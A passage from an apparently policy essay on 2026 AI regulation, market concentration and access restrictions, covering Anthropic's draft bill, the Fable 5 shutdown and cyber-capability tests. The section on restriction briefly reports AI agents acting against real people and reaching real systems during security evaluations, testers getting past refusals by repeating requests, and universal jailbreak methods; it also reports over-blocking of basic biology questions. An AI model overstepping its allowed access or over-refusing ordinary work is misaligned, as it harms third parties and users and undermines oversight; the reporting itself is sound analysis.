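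The calculation omits the fact that followers learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes from their models' answers. They would therefore probably slow down somewhat too, and might need more than 12 months to close the gap. It also omits falling computing costs, which would help them catch up sooner. Chinese followers also face US controls on technology exports, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wants to maintain. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so a policy that slows the American leaders while limiting Chinese developers' access to chips might not narrow the gap at all. The controls have a national security purpose, but they would also protect the leaders from some of their cheapest competitors.

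### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the president calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

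The accord would be a surprising result if the leading companies had been using safety to lock in their market position. They had the president's attention, yet the accord did not slow anyone down, and Meta could sign it while still opposing a slowdown. It also does not keep competitors out, because it is voluntary and companies can sell models without joining it.

It fits better with the other kind of influence, in which companies avoid a stricter rule by promising to behave well. Whether they avoided one depends on what the government would have done without the promise. An administration that prefers light regulation might have done nothing, in which case even a voluntary promise would be an improvement.

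The accord would matter more for competition if it became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force, and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Large companies already have audit departments and board committees. If Congress wrote these arrangements into law without exempting smaller developers, it would impose on them a structure that the largest companies had agreed to and could afford. This could burden newcomers later even if nobody planned it in September.

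Amodei has also supported Hassabis's idea of an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such an organisation could hire experts more easily than a government agency could. But its effect on competition would depend on whether developers had to belong to it to sell a model, and on how many votes the largest members had. An optional body that published tests would be a much lower barrier than a compulsory one that could expel members.

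### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had proposed in June that the government be able to block models, and the draft set a high threshold for doing so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

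Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework. Politico's account suggests the draft was narrower, because the framework would also have let an agency act against a developer just for failing to do the required testing. A developer that skipped its tests might be the least likely to know whether its model met the draft's conditions for blocking a model.

Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that was now on the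 defensive.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June suggests a more sympathetic explanation for the draft. Under the draft, officials would have needed evidence of an imminent and very large cyberattack to issue their order, and they probably wouldn't have found it. A company could reasonably want protection from a repeat of that order. But a threshold high enough to stop arbitrary orders will also stop some justified ones, such as one against a model that is likely to help someone kill 40 people.

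The draft also allowed developers to pay the evaluators of their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Karpf had criticised a similar arrangement a month earlier, when Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. He also thought that evaluators who earned a fifth of their Anthropic colleagues' salaries would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. A rule against payment by results would not solve this problem, because an evaluator could still hope for another contract or a permanent job.

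Of all the episodes in 2026, this one comes closest to documented capture, but it falls short. Anthropic had access to lawmakers. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had given the text to a small number of congressional offices. The draft would have benefited Anthropic, and critics identified a plausible loss to the public, but Congress did not adopt it. Cimino said that the offices had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and usually favours stricter safety rules, was still troubled that Anthropic had offered such a weak text as a starting point for negotiations.

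The draft is also poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to exclude its rivals. A high threshold for blocking models protects every developer the bill covers, so if the draft was an attempt at capture, it was corrosive capture. A challenger that could not afford a long suspension might benefit more than Anthropic.

Publicity seems to have influenced Anthropic, which said within four days of the leak that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum standard that states can exceed. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm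 they cause, even when they have complied with safety law, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

These positions would burden Anthropic, which would be subject to stricter state laws and could lose a lawsuit even if it followed every federal rule. They would also burden smaller companies, which would have to deal with different rules in different states and have less money to pay damages. But Amodei's essay is easier to revise than a bill, so the text Anthropic next gives Congress will be better evidence of what it is willing to accept.

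## Would stricter access rules push consumers towards a few providers?

Critics of controlled access predict that when rules remove some AI services, customers of those services will move to the large companies that remain. Whether they do depends on what alternatives they have, how hard it is to switch, and whose service the rule restricts. If small companies that host open-weight models can't afford to comply, their customers may end up with OpenAI or Google. But a rule that takes a leading company's best model off the market, as the export order of June 2026 did, could send customers away from the leaders.

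### What people can do when they lose a service

When a model is withdrawn, the easiest response is often to stay with the same company and use an older one. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers still had Claude Opus 4.8. Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers' applications to many models. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5, in its four days on sale, received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Most of the work sent to these two models could therefore continue as before.

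People who lose a whole service may turn to another large provider, especially one they already use. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 65.8 per cent of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT, the market leader, in May 2026, so most of them would already have had an alternative if Claude had closed that month. Only 3.7 per cent of ChatGPT's users also used Claude, and most would have had to find a new service if ChatGPT had closed. Across all the apps, 86 per cent of people used just one chatbot, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) in July.

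Open-weight models are another option, but the best ones are too big for a home computer. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released during the Fable 5 shutdown, has 744 billion parameters, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Even at four bits per parameter, it would need about 372 gigabytes of memory, so most people would need a company to host it. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only about 14 gigabytes, and Willison (2026) was running one, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop in November. A rule that put hosts out of business would leave most people with only these smaller models.

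People can also use a foreign service that the rule doesn't cover, or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the country they are connecting from. A VPN helps only if the service still runs in another country and doesn't check identity. It would not have helped with the Fable 5 shutdown, because Anthropic disabled the model everywhere. Finally, people can stop using chatbots. Apptopia estimated in May that about 43 per cent of American mobile phone users had never used a chatbot app.

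### What keeps people where they are

Saved history discourages users from switching providers. A user can paste a list of preferences into a competitor's app in a few minutes, but moving the details of a long project is harder. A monthly subscription is a smaller obstacle, since cancelling one forfeits at most a few weeks' fees. Businesses lose more by switching if they have trained their staff on one service and connected it to their own files.

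Defaults also affect which providers consumers use. Gemini's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from about 13 to 25 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026, and Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested that Google's built-in distribution could limit competitors' growth. But distribution did not prevent Microsoft's consumer Copilot app from losing 84 per cent of its American daily users between March and July, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) for September.

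Consumers can take up a rival AI service quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March 2026, ChatGPT users angry about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shared guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store. Claude's share of American daily app users rose from 1.3 per cent in December to 16.6 per cent in July. But the proportion of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose between January and May, so many newcomers had apparently added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Adding a service is easier than leaving one and its saved history behind.

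### A provider leaves the market

Suppose four providers have 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent of a market. The HHI is:

50² + 25² + 15² + 10² = 3,450

A new safety rule then forces the smallest provider to close. If its customers move to the remaining providers in proportion to their size, the shares become 55.6, 27.8 and 16.7 per cent and the index rises to about 4,136. If half of the customers join a new entrant instead, the entrant gets 5 per cent of the market and the index rises to only about 3,758. The table shows other possibilities.

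| What the smallest provider's customers do | HHI afterwards |
|---|---|
| All join a new entrant | 3,450 |
| All join the third-largest provider | 3,750 |
| Half join a new entrant, half spread in proportion | 3,758 |
| All spread in proportion | 4,136 |
| Half stop using AI, half spread in proportion | 4,136 |
| All join the largest provider | 4,450 |

The index measures only how the remaining customers are divided among providers, so it is the same whether all the customers find another provider or half of them give up. A regulator who looked only at the index would miss those who gave up.

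If the rule was too expensive for the smallest provider in this example, it may also be too expensive for the new entrant. Entry is more plausible if the newcomer is exempt from the rule, is based abroad, or builds on a larger company's approved model. In the last case, it would add competition among apps but not among models.

Now suppose the rule restricts the largest provider, and a fifth of its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size. The shares become 40, 30, 18 and 12 per cent, and the index falls to 2,968.

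### Where customers went during the Fable 5 shutdown

The best week-by-week figures on the shutdown come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a self-published study, calculated each company's share of the text that developers sent through the service.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
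| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The study concluded that Zhipu took most of the share Anthropic lost. Zhipu did gain, but GLM-5.2 came out at almost the same time as the shutdown and cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have attracted developers anyway. DeepSeek and Google lost more share over the month than Anthropic did, although nobody had suspended their models. About half of Anthropic's fall from its peak only reversed the gain from Fable 5's launch. Its traffic in the last week of June was still higher than before the launch, because OpenRouter as a whole had grown. The study also slightly overstates Zhipu's rise, since its daily figures imply that an older GLM model already had nearly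 2 per cent of traffic in early June.

Concentration on OpenRouter, measured by the HHI for the eight companies in the study, fell from about 1,735 in the week of the shutdown to about 1,385 two weeks later. Critics of access rules expect the opposite, but this order restricted one of the largest providers and did not restrict small ones. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch models by changing a line of code, so they can switch much more easily than most consumers.

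Companies' spending changed less. Ramp, a payments company that tracks what American businesses buy, found in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 per cent, while OpenAI's share stayed almost flat at 39.5 per cent. Only 5.8 per cent of businesses that bought AI used platforms offering many models, which Ramp treats as a rough proxy for using open-weight and Chinese models. Of those, 96.4 per cent also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so they had mostly added a supplier rather than replaced one.

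Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, blamed the shutdown for most of a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June. But the company's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by July.

Claude's daily app users in the United States peaked in June, the month of the shutdown, while ChatGPT's fell by 1.7 per cent. There was no visible rush from Claude to ChatGPT. Most Claude users had little reason to switch, because Fable 5 came with paid plans and only a minority of users pay.

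None of these sources tracks individual customers from one service to another, and none covers a small provider that a safety rule forced to close. The shutdown also lasted only 19 days, and customers may have expected the model to return. Their response shows what people do when they briefly lose one model, which is a much milder event than the one critics fear.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban and the restrictions on DeepSeek

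In an older example, people in Italy lost a whole service when the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. It returned about four weeks later. Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the block. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

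Researchers disagree about how much the ban harmed people. The same paper found that Italian software developers with an organisational affiliation were about half as likely as usual to publish a release during the first two working days, and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a revised study of more than 36,000 developers, found no significant overall change in output over four working days. Less experienced developers produced more at first, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them.

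*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent. It also found that novices gained the most productivity from access. The length of the studies may explain part of the difference in their results, because developers can keep busy with work already under way for four days but not for four weeks.

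These studies measured work and attempts to evade the ban, but not which chatbots people switched to. Anyone who switched would have made the market less concentrated, because the ban removed ChatGPT, the market leader. People who used a VPN stayed with ChatGPT. Alternatives were much weaker in 2023, when Claude and Google's Bard had just launched, so Italians today would have less reason to evade a similar ban.

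Restrictions on DeepSeek would be a more useful test, because they affect a challenger. Italy's authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads the next month. But we can't infer the effect of such restrictions from DeepSeek's small share of American chatbot visits, since many Americans might have avoided a Chinese service anyway. Developers used it far more, and it handled 22.6 per cent of the text on Vercel's gateway in June 2026, but there is no comparable figure from before and after a ban. A ban on the app also doesn't stop other companies from hosting DeepSeek's open-weight models.

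### How unequal access could harm consumers

Higher prices are the harm economists would look for first. Anthropic's pricing of Fable 5 is a useful case, although the shutdown did not cause the pricing dispute. According to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* (2026), the company had always planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for it by use. After the model returned, Anthropic rescheduled the change for 8 July, then postponed it to 12 July after users complained, Android Authority (2026) reported. It then postponed the change by another week, probably because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, according to The Decoder (2026).

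From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans for up to half of a subscriber's usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited competition from OpenAI and attributed Anthropic's original plan to worries about computing capacity. So one strong rival was enough to get customers a better deal. But the government had limited OpenAI's release until 9 July. If the limits had lasted through the summer, Anthropic would have faced less pressure to improve its offer. An access rule can therefore raise the price of one company's model by keeping another's off the market.

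Price also limits access, independently of safety rules. Subscribers to Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits to use Fable 5, even for harmless questions, while those paying $100 or $200 a month did not.

A second possible harm is that the public gets a weaker version while selected organisations get the stronger one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the relaunch some users found basic biology questions blocked and programming more restricted. According to FoxxeLabs, Anthropic estimated before the shutdown that safeguards sent fewer than 5 per cent of sessions to the older model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded 8 per cent in its own tasks, mostly scientific ones. People using the model for everyday tasks, such as planning a holiday, would rarely notice these limits.

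Unequal access to AI models matters more when the organisation with the stronger model is in a dispute with people who lack it. If a bank uses a stronger model to repair its software, its customers benefit. But if an insurer could use one to contest claims while its customers had only a weaker one, the customers would be worse off even if their own model had not changed. Today's vetted-access programmes mostly cover security work, so this harm would arise only if companies or governments extended selective access to general reasoning.

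Identity checks could reduce people's privacy. Compare the Cloud's *Claude Fable 5 led AI model conversations on X in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with new identity checks, but this is weak evidence because the piece summarises social media discussion and describes the 19-day shutdown as lasting "several days". The documented checks are for security professionals. If they spread to ordinary users, someone with a question about an illness or an abusive partner might decide not to ask it. Others might rather show their passport to Google than to an unfamiliar start-up, which would help the largest companies even if every provider faced the same rule.

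Data retention rules raise a similar problem. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that they had slowed the adoption of Fable 5. Hammond attributes the rules to the Trump administration, although Anthropic already required conversations to be stored for 30 days when the model launched. A business that won't accept this requirement can use a different model. If every leading provider had the same requirement, the business would have to accept it, run an open-weight model or do without.

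Refusals do more harm when the provider doesn't explain them. A customer who knows that a filter misread a chemistry question can rephrase it, but one who gets a vague refusal or a secretly weakened answer may not realise that another service would help. Customers then stay with a provider that serves them badly, which weakens competition even where alternatives exist.

The worry about narrower viewpoints is more speculative. If most people relied on two or three models, those developers' decisions about which political or medical arguments to present would affect almost everyone. But more providers would not guarantee a wider range of views, because companies train on similar text and learn from each other's models. Some of the cheapest alternatives come from China, where censorship is another concern. A good test would be to ask the same contested questions of the models available before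 and after a restriction.

### Do most people need the restricted models?

The main counterargument is that most consumers would lose very little. Businesses had access to Fable 5 from July but mostly chose other models. Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens they bought from Anthropic in its first month back, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, told Hammond. Accel has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, so he had no obvious reason to play down demand for its best model.

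Cheaper models are also good enough for much work. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that 84 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art. The six that carried most of the traffic delivered about 77 per cent of frontier performance at 2.5 per cent of Fable 5's price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the average price businesses paid per token had fallen by 41 per cent from its March peak, and that some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

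These figures measure what people will pay for, which can differ from what they need. Fable 5 was the most expensive model on the market, so companies that paid for each token had good reason to save it for hard problems, while consumers with a flat subscription did not. Some consumers need a strong model only once or twice a year, for example to understand a diagnosis or prepare for a court hearing. They would hardly appear in the usage data, but could lose a lot if the model were unavailable when they needed it.

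Falling prices protect consumers only as long as rules let cheap models improve. A rule restricting every model that matches Fable 5's general ability would affect a few expensive products in 2026, and people could easily use something else. Within a year or two, the cheap and open-weight alternatives would reach the same level and fall under the rule too. Their developers would then have to verify customers, weaken the models or stop releasing them. A rule limited to a specific danger, such as designing pathogens, would let cheap models keep improving at almost everything consumers use them for.

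## Does restricting access reduce danger enough to justify it?

Access rules could be justified even if they raise prices and protect a few companies from competition, because they might prevent a much larger harm. The clearest evidence comes from hacking tests, in which a model attacks a simulated network and testers see how far it gets.

### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks that it builds. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest, Zero Energy, without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra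 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for each model.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-defended company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But the missing safeguards make the test more useful for judging access rules, because it measures what attackers could do if they got past the safeguards or stole the model. It doesn't measure how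 often attackers would succeed at either.

The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when its user gives it only a general goal.

### The case for restriction

Skilled hackers are scarce and expensive. A model that can break into a network for $168 would be valuable to criminals who can't hire them. A company that keeps those criminals from using the model makes their work harder.

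A company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses most of its controls. The safeguards that remain are those trained into the model, such as refusals. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these barely slowed its testers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

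Having few providers may also make oversight easier. A regulator can visit three or four companies, read their logs and make them fix a problem, but nobody can supervise everyone who has downloaded a model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes a similar argument about specialised tools that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. It proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Checking users at the start also gives the provider a basis for overseeing their later use.

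The evidence on biological weapons is thinner than the evidence on hacking, because nobody can run a realistic test. Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and found it new, limited and often speculative. Models have improved greatly since then. In a later experiment, novices solved difficult biological problems much more accurately with a chatbot than with the internet alone, and most had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These results give more reason to worry about the models, but they also cast doubt on filters as the solution. Making a weapon would also take materials and laboratory skill, which the experiment did not test.

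### A head start for defenders

Even a temporary restriction can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have a similar tool. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in the UK institute's hacking tests, and the institute describes this gap as preparation time.

Defenders have used some of that time. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in their first two months. In November Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month. It is unclear how many of these repairs depended on restricted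 models.

But after a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair, and every hospital, bank and council that runs the software has to install it. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a mistake by an agent reconfiguring a hospital's network could shut down a ward.

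On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, and the agency said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

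Both sides can cite these findings. Open models helped the attackers, as supporters of restriction would expect, but the resellers show that people can get around access controls. Keeping the newest models from the public would also have done little to stop attacks on weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix.

### What restriction can't prevent

A company can withhold an ability from attackers only until another developer offers it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The UK institute thought such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of improvements in programming and in working independently. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could delay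 attackers only while OpenAI's safeguards also held and open-weight developers had not caught up.

Closed models are not necessarily safe. In February the UK's AI Security Institute described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can also lose control of models during their own tests. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. No rule about customers would have prevented this. AI agents also acted against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test at the UK institute. Limiting dangerous models to a few organisations reduces the number of places where this can happen, but those organisations still need outside scrutiny.

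Restricting access makes outside scrutiny harder. Outsiders sometimes find faults that a developer has missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Some safety research, including part of the UK institute's work, requires access to a model's weights. Developers could give researchers access without giving it to the public, but each developer would then choose who looks for its mistakes, unless someone else selected the researchers.

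Publishing a fix works less well for open-weight models than for open-source software. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a repair that nearly every user will want. If someone finds that an open-weight model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to make weapons will keep the old one.

### Konwinski's "permissioned frontier"

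In the summer of 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, made a broader argument against exclusion in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts much of the case for restriction. He writes that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, that he takes these dangers seriously, and that centralising access can seem reasonable to anyone who does. He considers many of the people who run the leading laboratories thoughtful, and he does not ask for "openness at all costs".

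He objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". One of his examples is Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. In his view, the company's main mistake was assuming it had the right to decide, and its later reversal did not change that.

Konwinski also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and he credits progress in medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. These examples support only part of his argument, because both fields combine open criticism with strict limits on use. Medicines must be tested before they are sold, and aeroplanes must be certified before they carry passengers.

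His preferred solution, a publicly supported research commons, would probably need some limits too, because someone would have to decide who could use its most advanced models. But a company that competes with some of the applicants would no longer make that decision. Supporters of restriction will find this part of his argument hardest to answer, since even a necessary restriction doesn't have to be controlled by a private company.

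### The open-weight letter

The disagreement became public in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower cost. According to PPC Land, reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies (Fortune, 2026). According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 77 organisations had signed by 27 July and 235 by 2 August. Willison interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban.

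Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own models, lower prices and keep customers from depending on one provider. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control them once they are published and modified versions are difficult to trace. But it says closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique but accepts targeted measures against unlawful copying.

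Many signatories would gain from what they asked for. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that can save money by using open models. Meta and Mistral have published such models. Databricks and Perplexity, which Konwinski co-founded, also signed.

It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI signed, because they sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both joined over the weekend after the letter appeared. The letter did not commit them to publishing anything, so they gave up little by signing and may have gained some goodwill. Their signing also left Anthropic as the only one of the three defending a business model they all depend on, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out.

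David Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its closed models from competition, according to Quartz. Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

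Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. These proposals are consistent with his denial, but the chip controls and the action against distillation would make it harder for Chinese companies to produce the best open-weight models, so American businesses could have fewer good open models to choose from even without a ban.

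He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disagreed mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's argument about defenders draws mostly on cybersecurity, so it does not answer this concern.

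### Could the same test for everyone work as a ban?

A safety test can apply equally to all models but block only open ones. Suppose a developer may release a model only if the public couldn't use it to carry out a serious cyberattack. A closed model with that ability could pass if its filters worked, but an equally capable open-weight model would fail because users could remove its safeguards. The rule would therefore ban open weights above a certain level of ability, though it would not affect weaker open models.

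The effect depends on where regulators set that level. If they had set it at GPT-6.2 Astra's ability in November 2026, and open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind, the rule would start to block open releases between March and June 2027. Those developers could take longer to reach that level. The UK institute warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

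Blocking those releases could still be right. If the public could use the open model to attack a hospital but couldn't do so with the closed one, the test would have found a real difference in danger. The test would be unfair only if testers trusted closed models too readily. To avoid this, they would have to attack a closed model's filters as hard as they try to retrain an open model, and consider whether someone could steal its weights or resell access to it. Amodei had already proposed in June that developers of advanced models meet strong standards for protecting their weights.

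Developers might pass the test by keeping dangerous material out of an open model's training data. The AI Security Institute found that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Filtering seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can write good software without knowing much virology. A model that writes good software will probably also be good at finding flaws in it, so a uniform test is more likely to amount to a ban on open models if it covers hacking.

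A national test has the same weakness Amodei saw in a ban on Chinese models. If a Chinese developer published a model that failed the American test, legitimate American companies might have to stop using it, while criminals could still download it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Sacks expects China not to adopt the same constraints, and predicted that an American testing agency would "create long queues" of models waiting for approval, Fortune reported.

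The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating models by their abilities, risks and enforceable controls, rather than by openness alone.

### Making attacks do less harm

Societies can also prepare for attackers who have powerful AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences centred on resilience, now the most neglected part. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect it to transform society no faster than people and organisations can change.

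For a hospital, resilience could mean installing software fixes promptly, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and training staff to work without computers for a day. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations for protecting the systems that control physical equipment such as industrial machinery. These measures work whether an attacker has an open model, a stolen one or none at all. They also don't require anyone to decide who may use AI, so they give the leading developers no control over their rivals.

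The main weakness of resilience is that it takes time, and Kapoor and colleagues' own view of organisational change suggests why. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay they link to, describes fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such caution is sensible, but it means many organisations will be slow to adopt AI defences, while criminals don't have to wait for a safety review. In the short term, then, resilience is a poor substitute for restriction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presented the two as complements, and the NCSC's evidence fits that view, since the delay that restriction provides does little for organisations that leave familiar weaknesses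 unrepaired.

### What the balance depends on

The value of a head start depends on how long restriction delays attackers and how quickly defenders work in the meantime. Suppose defenders fix a constant share r of the remaining serious flaws each month. After t months they will have fixed this share of the original flaws:

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

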